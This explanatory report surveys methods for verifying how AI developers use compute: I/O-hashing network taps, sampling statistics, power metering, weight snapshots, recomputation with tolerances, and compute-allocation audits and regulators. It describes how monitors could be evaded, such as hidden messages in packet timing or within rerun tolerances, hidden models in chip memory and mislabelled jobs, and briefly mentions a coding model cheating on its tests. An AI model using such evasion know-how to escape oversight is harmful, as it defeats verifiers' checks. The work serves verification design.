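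*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit where the network enters a data centre and hash everything that goes in or out. The company and the verifier don't have to trust the same processor. An optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the company a copy of whatever the verifier receives, so the company can confirm that it contains only hashes. The device also rewrites the technical fields in each data packet and evens out the packets' timing, since a company could use either to send hidden messages out.

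The verifier never has to examine all of the records. If a fraction *p* of them is false and the verifier checks *k* at random, then

> chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, a company that misreports 0.1% of its records has a 96% chance of being caught. That chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a site with ten times the traffic needs no more checks.

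A device at the edge of the site can detect the results of hidden work only when they leave it. A company could train a model inside and keep it there. Cankaya and colleagues say they are working on taps for the internal network to address this. Their design also assumes that data has no other way out, such as an unreported cable or a radio transmitter, so inspectors would have to guard the building.

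They expect a demonstration device to take a small team of engineers a few months to build, using comparatively cheap components. So far they have only simulated it in software, at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. They note that other teams have built similar filters that run at that speed, but nobody has shown that the complete device works.

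### Power and other physical measurements

Power meters are cheap and reveal very little about a company's models, which makes them attractive to both sides. A verifier could try to tell training from inference by the pattern of power use, since a training run tends to keep thousands of chips working in step, while inference rises and falls with customers' demand. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult if a state is trying to disguise the work. They consider it more feasible if the verifier gets temporary access to the code, because it could then run known workloads and learn the power pattern of each.

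Even a rough classification of chip activity could help a verifier decide when to inspect. A commenter on Cankaya's draft *A System Overview for Near Term Low Trust AI Compute* (2026) suggests sorting activity into training, inference and "potentially training", using measurements that cloud companies already collect to run their data centres. A result of "potentially training" would trigger an inspection, so it wouldn't have to prove what the chips were doing.

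Baker and colleagues use the meters for compute accounting, which compares the declared work with what the chips did. Suppose 1,000 H100s drew enough power in a 30-day month to have been busy 90% of the time, but the declared work would have kept them busy only 60% of the time. That leaves 216,000 chip-hours unaccounted for. At 40% utilisation, that is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or half the compute used to train Chinchilla.

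Converting power to work is the weak step in this calculation. Chips that run badly written software may draw a lot of power and accomplish little, so a company could blame the difference on inefficiency. To check that claim, the verifier has to know how efficiently the declared work should have run and how much power it should have drawn. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. They also want someone to develop suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures.

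### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they hold in memory, which would give the verifier more direct evidence. On a server that only answers users, every snapshot should contain the weights of a declared model, and those weights should never change. If the server is training a model, the weights should change, and the developer's records must list the data, code and settings that lead from one snapshot to the next. The verifier can then load a snapshot, repeat the recorded steps and check whether they produce the next one.

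The compute and storage needed for checking depend on how often the chips save snapshots. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that occupies 100,000 chips for 29 days and saves 2,000 snapshots would save one about every 21 minutes. Each interval would contain 5 × 10²² FLOP, which a separate cluster of 1,000 chips could repeat in roughly 35 hours. Checking 20 intervals would add 1% to the run's compute. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, the weights alone would fill 2 terabytes per snapshot and 4,000 terabytes over the whole run. The developer would also have to save the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, which can take up several times as much space.

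A successful repeat shows that the recorded steps lead from one snapshot to the next, but not that the developer really took those steps. Baker and colleagues consider recognising data and code constructed to pass such a test an unsolved problem. A snapshot may also miss a second model elsewhere in the memory.

One way to remove hidden models is to wipe the chips' memory periodically. The verifier has the chips fill it with numbers that take some time to calculate, then asks for random pieces at short notice. Chips that stored the numbers can return them at once, without recalculating them. Afterwards, the company reloads the declared model. However, according to calculations in the forum post, a one-gigabyte model would occupy only 0.005% of the memory in a rack of 100 recent chips, so the wipe would have to cover more than 99.99% of the memory to exclude it. The author doubts that this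 is practical, partly because the verifier can't see some of the memory.

### A full recomputation check

Suppose a company says that a rack of servers is used only to answer users, with a model the company has declared. The two sides have agreed on the software and settings, and the verifier holds a hash of the model's weights. The verifier would then check the claim as follows.

1. **Log.** For every request, the company records the prompt, the reply, the model and the settings. It also records the seed for the random choices that the software made while it wrote the reply.
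2. **Commitment.** A network tap hashes each record and sends the hash to the verifier immediately. From then on, the company can't alter the record without the verifier noticing.
3. **Random selection.** Some weeks later the verifier picks 3,200 hashes at random. The company has to produce the matching records, and one that it can't produce needs an explanation.
4. **Rerun.** The records go to a small cluster that both sides have inspected and from which neither can take data. The cluster loads the declared model, reads in a prompt together with the logged reply, and calculates which token the model would have chosen at each position.
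5. **Comparison.** Software measures how far the logged tokens differ from the calculated ones. If the difference is within an agreed tolerance, the record passes. The verifier learns the result but doesn't read the messages.

The rerun takes little compute. Because the reply already exists, the cluster can process all of its tokens at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it. If the rack answers ten million requests a day, the 3,200 records are a tiny share of a day's work. Most of the money would go on taps, storage for the logs and the trusted cluster. The target in Cankaya's draft is to keep the cost of the whole system below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%. A cryptographic proof could replace the rerun, but Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, needs about 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, according to Help Net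 Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

### Why an honest rerun can differ

The comparison needs a tolerance because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. If it then adds another 4, it gets 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they add up millions of numbers, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling.

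Rounding differences are usually too small to change which token the model picks, but they can decide the choice when two tokens are almost tied. Every later token is then based on a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Qwen3-235B gave 80 different replies to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, with all deliberate randomness switched off. A verifier keeps one changed token from affecting the later ones by feeding in the logged reply, as in step 4, and comparing each token separately.

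The parties could also try to remove the differences. Software that always adds numbers in the same order gives identical results on identical chips, so the verifier can test whether the two outputs are equal. Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek has published such software for a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed.

One commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that exact reruns require every component to behave identically, including software that the company can't inspect, and that any update could change the results. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training. That distinction seems fair, because a treaty could require fixed software on the servers that answer users, but a developer changes its training software constantly.

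Training is also harder to verify because each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so small differences can build up. Snapshots help by giving the verifier a fresh starting point. But Scher wrote in June 2026 that methods for proving which data went into a model still needed research before they could be used. Cankaya suggests checking inference first and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready. Training across several data centres would be especially hard to verify, because the verifier would have to secure the links between the sites and handle a huge amount of traffic. Cankaya suggests tapping all the links but recording only a random selection, so that the company never knows which ones the verifier is watching.

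### How researchers set the tolerance

Karvonen and colleagues built a test for inference that allows for rounding. When a model writes, it gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce the random numbers. For each token in the log, the test calculates

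> divergence = total for the token the verifier would pick − total for the logged token

The divergence is zero if the two tokens are the same, small if they were almost tied, and large if the declared model would hardly ever have picked the logged token. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

To find out how much divergence is normal, the researchers ran the same model honestly on Nvidia A100 and H200 chips, and with the work split in different ways. They then altered the setup in four ways: compressing the model's weights to 4 bits, compressing the memory it keeps of the conversation, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, and using the wrong seed. They tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and collected about a million tokens for each setup. They evaluated the test at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest batches.

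The test detected the 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about one long reply. Detecting compressed conversation memory usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With the largest model, Qwen3-30B, the basic test missed the small temperature change when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips, because those runs varied so much. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the company, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. A verifier who wants a tight tolerance should therefore own the same hardware as the company.

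The experiment also showed that "honest" needs a definition. A widely used software package from Hugging Face differed from the reference software about as much as a server with compressed conversation memory did, and the researchers left the package out of their main honest group. An agreement would have to list the software it accepts as honest.

A second version of the test compares compressed samples of the model's internal values, which the company saves as the model writes. It detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens and needed 25 to 75% less data than earlier methods of this type. But it can't show that the model wrote the reply, because a company could run any text through the declared model and save the matching values.

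These are good results for catching a company that quietly substitutes a cheaper model, which was the researchers' main aim. They are weaker evidence that the method could verify a compute limit, because none of the altered servers was secretly training a model and the models tested were far smaller than the leading ones. The false-alarm rate is also too high for a treaty. A verifier who tested 3,200 batches from an honest company would get about 32 false alarms, and a dishonest company could try to pass off real violations as false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the verifier would need more tokens for each test.

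The tolerance also means that a company could hide messages in its choice among the replies that the test accepts. Using a 2025 experiment by Rinberg and colleagues with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token, out of a possible 17. Across 200,000 chips working at full capacity, that comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the company controls every reply, but it is still the largest leak remaining in their design. Exact reruns would close most of it, which is a strong reason for a treaty to require fixed software.

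### Accounting for the rest of the time

Even a perfect rerun shows only that the records in the log are true. The chips may have done other work that was never logged, so the verifier needs compute accounting here too.

If a rack had 100,000 chip-hours in a period, and reruns of a sample suggest that the logged replies took 70,000, the chips may have been idle for the other 30,000. Power meters can help check this, because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. Low power use during those hours would mean the chips were probably idle, and the company would have to explain high use. The remaining uncertainty comes from hours when chips were only partly busy. Chips that generate text one token at a time often wait for data from memory, so a rack can be fully occupied serving customers and still have spare computing capacity.

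The forum post's author would be confident that checks on inference substantially slow training only if the checks accounted for more than 95% of the computation or memory, wiped the memory every few minutes, or cut hidden communication to below 0.01% of the output. Any one of these would be enough. When the post appeared, the author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds, but later added that some probably would within months. The thresholds come from about a week's research and assume current training methods, so they are best treated as rough targets.

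A verifier who has accounted for all the chip time still doesn't know what the inference was for. The company can use it to run AI agents that write code and plan experiments, which matters a great deal under a rule that limits research. Scher considers running automatic classifiers on every prompt, reply and use of software tools to look for restricted research. But inference needs relatively few chips, so this would give high confidence only if the classifiers covered nearly every relevant cluster. For a limit on the share of compute that goes to research, checking the company's own records may be more practical.

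### How close the prototypes are

Engineers are now combining these methods in hardware, on a small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR test on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo is working separately on hashing network traffic, analysing power use and wiping memory. The same post describes a testbed at Lucid Computing, a startup that has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures.

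Lucid's arrangement is a better test of whether a method would survive a determined cheat, because the people who built the equipment don't decide how to test it. But the post is the companies' own account, and it gives no detection rates and no date by which either system could run in a working data centre. Cankaya and colleagues argue that even a single server with a tap and a checking server would be representative, because a larger site would mostly need more of the same hardware. That is plausible for the taps but less convincing for the rest of the system, because a site with 100,000 chips has constant repairs and software updates, each of which can produce a mismatch that somebody has to explain.

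In 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the approaches they had reviewed needed years of development. More people are working on these problems now. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss recomputation, physical sensors and related methods. But *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, says the tools were still not ready for use in December. David expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that verification tools would allow them to restart.

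*The Closing Window* (2026) describes similar fallbacks for states that don't trust the monitoring. They could show each other every workload in full, which would expose the secrets that hashes and trusted clusters are meant to protect. As a last resort, they could disconnect the chips and let the other side's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. That needs hardly any new technology, but the owners could no longer train models or earn income from serving customers.

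## Can auditors check a company's own account of its compute?

An AI developer needs software to assign jobs to chips, and that software can record every job. Anthropic built its own software to spread work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Under a verified compute allocation disclosure, a company would use such records to report regularly how it divides its compute among uses, and an outside auditor would check the report. The auditor wouldn't need new hardware to begin, but would have to start from the company's own figures.

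Parts of the idea are years old. *Improving verifiability in AI development*, by OpenAI and co-authors, recommended third-party audits and asked at least one laboratory to measure a single project's compute in great detail. On 10 November 2026 Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposed the disclosures as a first step towards "pacing", which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability. He rates his confidence in the argument as medium. A week later Dean and Larsen published a four-step procedure.

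Lifland wants to measure research as well as large training runs because of what he calls a software overhang. If a government delays only the runs, researchers keep finding better algorithms, and the company can use all of them at once when it gets permission to train. This could cause a sudden jump in ability.

Chip-hours are also easier to count than risk is to assess, although someone still has to decide what the chips were doing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a system in which companies may advance when they can show that it is safe, and says this would be ideal if run well. But risk assessments are subjective, which makes such a system more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government than one that counts compute.

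### From the log to the published figures

In Dean and Larsen's first step, the company logs every job, with the number of hours each chip worked on it, the type of chip and the dates. An entry for research also names the person responsible and identifies the code and datasets. If an AI agent started the job, or the job started other jobs or agents, the entry links to those jobs or agents so that an auditor can follow a chain of automated work. An entry for customer use records the model, the customer's access key, the number of tokens and whether the company later trained on the conversations. The company also keeps the text unless a zero-data-retention contract forbids it, in which case the auditor can see the number of tokens but can't read the conversations.

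The second step turns the log into shares of compute. The company first converts its different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and the choice of conversion ratio can change the result a lot. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips of one type for research and 100,000 of another to serve customers. If both types count equally, research takes half of the compute. If the research chips count double because they do arithmetic twice as fast, research takes two-thirds. Either ratio might be defensible, since chips with slower arithmetic but fast memory can be just as good at inference. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios, and an auditor should also check that the ratios don't change between reports without a reason.

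Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks that it hasn't started using. Dean and Larsen give this example of the result:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
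| Idle | 7% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |

The first and last lines add up to 66%, which is probably why Dean and Larsen use that figure when they compare a company before and after pacing. They also define a category for internal inference, such as evaluations, the staff's coding agents and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. The example has no line for this category, so the research lines presumably include it.

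The example is hypothetical but close to Tom's Hardware's estimate for Anthropic. In that estimate, at least 66% of compute costs went to training, research and internal use, at most 27% to paying customers and at most about 7% to free users. These are shares of cost rather than of compute, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the cost of chips that switch between research and customers. An auditor would have to examine that method first.

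In the third step, the company publishes the split, for example every two weeks. The report would explain how the company and the auditor arrived at the figures, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error. It would also describe a random sample of the projects that the company classified as non-capabilities work. Frequent reports make it harder to hide a burst of research in a yearly average. Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear where a false statement carries a penalty, eventually in financial disclosures. They expect a chief executive who has to sign the figures to start checking them internally.

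A partial figure can be almost useless without a baseline. OpenAI recently said that it had increased the share of its compute used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. That share could now be 0.5% or 50%, depending on whether it started at 0.005% or 0.5%.

### How the work compares with a financial audit

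The fourth step is the audit. Lifland has the auditor confirm the declared uses and rule out undeclared ones, the same two tasks that Baker and colleagues give any verifier.

Financial auditors face a similar pair of tasks. They compare the books with evidence from outside the company, examine a sample of entries and give an opinion. To find out whether a company has invented income, they pick entries in the books and look for the sale behind each one. A company under a research cap is tempted instead to leave jobs out of its log, and sampling the log can't reveal a missing job. The auditor therefore has to start from chips, bills and contracts and check that the log accounts for them, which accountants call a completeness test.

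Suppose the company's log covers 200,000 H100-equivalents. Over two weeks these provide 67.2 million chip-hours, and the company reports that 20% went to capabilities research. The auditor finds cloud invoices for another 15,000 H100-equivalents missing from the log, which add 5 million chip-hours. If the company used all of them for capabilities research, the true share was nearly 26%.

The company's asset register should match the chips in its racks, and its invoices should match the chips it rents. Electricity bills offer a rougher check. A site that uses far more power than its registered chips could draw has either unregistered chips or very inefficient cooling. If a job looks doubtful, the auditor could ask for part of it to be rerun, though recomputation has limits.

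A compute auditor could ask a company's cloud providers to confirm its account, much as a financial auditor asks a bank to confirm a balance. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers should have legal obligations in AI regulation because they can help verify compliance. According to UA.News, Anthropic gets its compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so an auditor could collect four independent statements. Some of these suppliers also compete with Anthropic and would have little reason to help it hide research, although none would want to lose such a large customer. The suppliers could confirm how many chips they provided, but often not what Anthropic used them for.

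Compute is also so expensive that it is hard to keep out of the accounts. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-equivalent hour, Anthropic's $8.9 billion bill for the first half of 2026 would correspond to about 4.5 billion hours, or about a million H100-equivalents running continuously. If a company with that bill logged half as many hours, the auditor would ask why. The check is crude, because prices differ between contracts and some of the money pays for other infrastructure, but it uses a number that the company has already given to investors.

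Financial auditors judge a company's books against detailed accounting rules, but auditors of compute have no comparable standard. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that nobody has agreed on which activities to count as compute or how to report them. The only public guidelines its authors knew of came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large technology companies. The paper's first principle is to count all the compute that a project used. Without a common rule, two honest companies could do identical work and publish different breakdowns of their compute.

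A financial auditor gives an opinion that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning none large enough to mislead an investor. Compute auditors would need a similar threshold, and Dean and Larsen want them to state an error rate as well. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of compute among what a verifier can check now or in the near future. The bills and registers support that view for the amount, but the allocation depends on labels that invoices cannot confirm.

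### What a sample can catch

The auditor tests the labels by sampling projects at random. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe, for example, 30 non-capabilities projects, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. In effect, the auditor picks a random chip-hour and examines the project that used it. Large projects are therefore more likely to be selected, and a company gains little by mislabelling many tiny ones.

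The formula for samples of network traffic, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, also applies here, where *p* is the mislabelled share of the compute in the pool and *k* is the number of draws. If 5% is mislabelled, the probability that 30 draws include at least one mislabelled item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. With 90 draws, it is 99%.

But the auditor also has to recognise the item. A reviewer may open a project called "robustness testing", find code and data that fit the description and approve it, even though its main result was a more capable model. If the reviewer recognises a misclassified item with probability *r*, the chance of at least one detection falls to 1 − (1 − pr)ᵏ. For p = 5%, this gives:

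| Reviewer recognises | 30 draws | 90 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Every misclassified item | 79% | 99% |
| Half of them | 53% | 90% |
| One in five | 26% | 60% |

Sampling more items can make up for a reviewer who sometimes misses one, but not for a reviewer who never recognises a particular kind. If the company and the auditor share a mistaken definition, the auditor could examine every project and still find nothing wrong.

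Finding one bad item doesn't show how much compute the company mislabelled, either. One bad item in a sample of 30 suggests an error rate of about 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1% to 17%. The auditor would have to sample many more items before stating an error rate.

Sampling each category separately would help. In the example, non-capabilities research takes 4% of all compute. If a company hid capabilities work using another 1% of all compute in that category, a fifth of the category would be hidden work, and 30 draws from it would have a 99.9% chance of including some. Auditors would be less likely to find the same amount hidden among customer requests. They could also examine the largest jobs first. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors sort jobs by compute and check whether the biggest are capabilities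 research. Financial auditors often combine the two methods, checking every item above a certain value and a sample of the rest.

### The line between capabilities and safety research

Dean and Larsen count any compute that makes models more capable as capabilities compute, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and the internal inference that supports any of these. It would also include a project that teaches a coding model not to cheat on its tests. The company could reasonably describe that project as safety work because it makes the model more trustworthy, but it also makes the model a better programmer. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't give a crisp definition, but they think the exact line matters little as long as nobody can use compute classified as non-capabilities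 to advance capabilities substantially.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three tests for a definition. First, restricting the compute that the definition covers should slow AI progress substantially. Second, the restriction should still do so when companies rename or adjust their work to escape it. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is. Westover and Sheffield point out that a definition covering everything an AI company does would pass all three.

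They want a narrower definition so that companies can spend the rest of their compute on safety research and on serving customers, whose access spreads power and information about what the models can do. They say the boundary is too fuzzy for perfect classification, so they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That suits an auditor who samples by compute, but it leaves out the algorithmic research that Scher (2026) worries about, which uses little compute. If the definition proves too hard to apply, they would stop exempting narrow safety research or narrow product development.

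Under the wide definition, a safety project, such as one that stops a model from cheating, would compete for compute within the 20% cap with projects that only make the model more capable, and a company might well choose the latter. The narrow definition gives every research team a reason to describe its work as safety. The wide definition is easier to audit, because the reviewer only has to decide whether a project improves capabilities and doesn't have to weigh that improvement against the project's value for safety.

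If a limit covered all research, auditors would not have to distinguish one kind of research from another. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends, among other restrictions, a hard cap on the total compute that a company may use for research and development. The auditor would still have to separate research from customer service, but this is simpler because a customer request comes with an access key and usually a payment. A fixed cap would also stop research from growing with the company's fleet, as a percentage cap would allow. OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so a 20% cap would have allowed it to use 340,000 for research, almost as many as its whole fleet a year earlier. But a hard cap would hit safety research hardest unless the rule exempted it, and auditors would then have to distinguish safety research from other research.

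### The 6% claim

Dean and Larsen argue that their four steps wouldn't be enough in a real slowdown, when companies would be under strong pressure to get around the rules. They claim that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even then.

That figure is a projection based on their own argument about what stronger audits could achieve, rather than an error rate measured by auditing a real developer. An auditor can calculate the part of the error that comes from sampling. If a reviewer who recognises every misclassified item finds none in 49 random draws, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 6% of the pool is misclassified. A reviewer who recognises only half of them would have to check 99 draws, finding none, to support the same conclusion. After 30 draws with none found, even a perfect reviewer can rule out only a rate above about 9.5% at the same confidence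 level.

Statistics can't establish the chance that a company has compute elsewhere, or that an auditor misses well-disguised research, because both depend on how hard people try to hide them. The only way to estimate these chances is to let someone try. A company could let a separate team plant mislabelled jobs in its log and see how many the auditors find. Until someone has done this, 6% is best read as a target.

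If the target is a margin of error of 6 percentage points of all compute, whether that is accurate enough depends on the limit. A company that cut capabilities research from 66% of its compute to a reported 20% might actually be at 26%, which would still be a large reduction. Under a 10% cap, which Lifland mentions as an example, the same error would allow 16%, more than one and a half times the limit. For a fleet the size of OpenAI's in 2025, 6% is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. The method therefore suits a limit on the share of compute used for a given purpose much better than a ban on individual large runs.

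Dean and Larsen worry most about capabilities work that uses compute left out of the company's own account or that is labelled as something else. They warn that both can happen without anyone lying, because teams drift towards whatever the rule doesn't count. They propose that the company state explicitly that it does neither. They also mention deception by executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about. A signed statement gives an honest chief executive a reason to look for such conspiracies, but it does little about deception by the chief executive.

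### Responses from companies and critics

No developer is publicly known to have adopted the full procedure. Anthropic has come closest. It disclosed its compute costs in its stock-market filing of 26 October 2026 (International Business Times UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*), and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor how it divides its compute. In November its chief executive proposed legislation with five elements, including testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

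The speed limit Anthropic adopted is a delay and doesn't cap any share of compute. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is far too short. He compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

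Lifland's argument that delays need a compute disclosure applies even to this small promise. He notes that the auditor has to account for all the compute, and also show that no internal job ran the new model and that research didn't reach the company through a version sold to customers. The wording also raises the boundary problem, because Anthropic's rule concerns what research is "aimed at", while Dean and Larsen's category concerns its effects. The project that stops a coding model from cheating could use the new model on the first day under Anthropic's wording, even though Dean and Larsen's category would count it as capabilities work.

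Evaluators inside the company could do some of the auditing. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to admit evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but says evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. An auditor who can't open a project's code has to rely on the company's description of it, and is therefore less likely to recognise a mislabelled project.

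He also doubts that audits will have consequences, and thinks companies could game the risk reports that Amodei wants. As evidence, he says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, a Californian AI law, and kept a separate one that it treats as its real framework. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first publish their compute figures in the SB 53 framework, so his example supports their view that the figures should move to financial disclosures as soon as possible.

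Other critics question the purpose of verifying limits. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure where the frontier is. That is a serious problem for a rule based on what models can do, but less so for a count of chip-hours. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They still recommend more transparency about automated AI research and faster work on verification, partly because their own version of pacing, the IFP plan to move resources out of risky research, would be impossible to implement without preparation.

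A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no American statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, so an agency would struggle to require such reports today. A company can publish these reports voluntarily, but it could then choose its own auditor and definitions, and stop publishing when the figures became embarrassing.

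## Which national regulators and audit rules could be reused?

To make compute reports compulsory, a government could build a new agency or give the job to one that already inspects books, licenses chips or tests AI models. How well an existing body would fit depends on six things:

- its legal power to demand records or enter a site
- the relevant data it already collects
- its staff's technical skill
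- the secrecy rules that bind them
- its independence from the company it checks
- its reach abroad

On these tests the five main candidates compare roughly as follows.

| Test | Securities regulators and audit oversight | Export control agencies | Energy and data-centre reporting | Customer checks by cloud providers | National AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Strong for records, weak for sites | Strong at home | Moderate | By contract | Weak, except in the EU |
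| Data collected | Spending on compute | Chip licences and exports | Electricity use | Customer identity, chips rented | Model tests, and training FLOP in the EU |
| Technical skill | Good in accounting, weak in AI | Good on chips, weak on workloads | Good on power, weak on AI | Strong | Strong but thinly staffed |
| Secrecy rules | Strong | Strong on paper | Varies | By contract | Mostly by agreement |
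| Independence | Good for the agency, doubtful for auditors | Exposed to lobbying | Good | Poor | Limited where access is voluntary |
| Reach abroad | Companies that sell securities at home | Wherever the chips go | Almost none | The provider's own sites | Small, except in the EU |

The agencies with the strongest legal powers know little about AI workloads, and most of the people who understand those workloads work for AI developers or their suppliers.

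### Securities filings and the people who audit them

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can subpoena a listed company's records, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The SEC already receives a figure for compute, but in dollars. *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?* (Lorica, 2026) cites Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from 40 cents to $2.08. This shows investors that the business is improving, but a verifier can't use it to work out how many operations the chips performed, because the ratio also rises when Anthropic raises its prices or negotiates a discount on chips.

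The SEC could ask for chip-hours as well, but its job is to protect investors, and opponents would challenge a rule that served some other purpose. It faced this challenge after it told large companies in March 2024 to disclose greenhouse gas emissions that mattered to investors. States and business groups sued, and a year later the commission stopped defending the rule. A breakdown of compute is easier to justify as financial information, since compute is one of an AI developer's largest costs.

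Financial auditing also shows what can go wrong when a company pays the people who check it. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed in 2001, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid large debts. WorldCom, another Andersen client, collapsed the next year. The American audit profession had largely regulated itself until Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. Under the Act, companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors rather than managers choose them, and auditors can no longer sell most consulting services to the companies they audit.

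A compute auditor could depend on its clients even more than a financial auditor does. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and loses little income if one leaves, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a specialised auditor that upset one of them could lose a large part of its income. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah lawmakers are considering mandatory AI audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay the auditor. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on all developers, similar to the levy that funds the PCAOB.

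At the same event, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standard. This objection applies more strongly to safety audits than to an audit that counts chip-hours.

The PCAOB has also inspected confidential records in China, which a compute verifier might one day have to do. Chinese authorities refused for years to let it see the working papers of audit firms there, citing state secrets among their reasons. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if the refusals continued. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, and that autumn PCAOB inspectors examined papers from firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. The threat worked because the companies wanted American investors, but a Chinese AI developer without an American listing does not have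 that reason to cooperate.

### Export controls and customer checks

BIS, the American export control agency, already licenses AI chips, and since 19 November 2026 its rules have also covered who uses them remotely. Before that, Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent them in other countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Under the new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the site will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such compute have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

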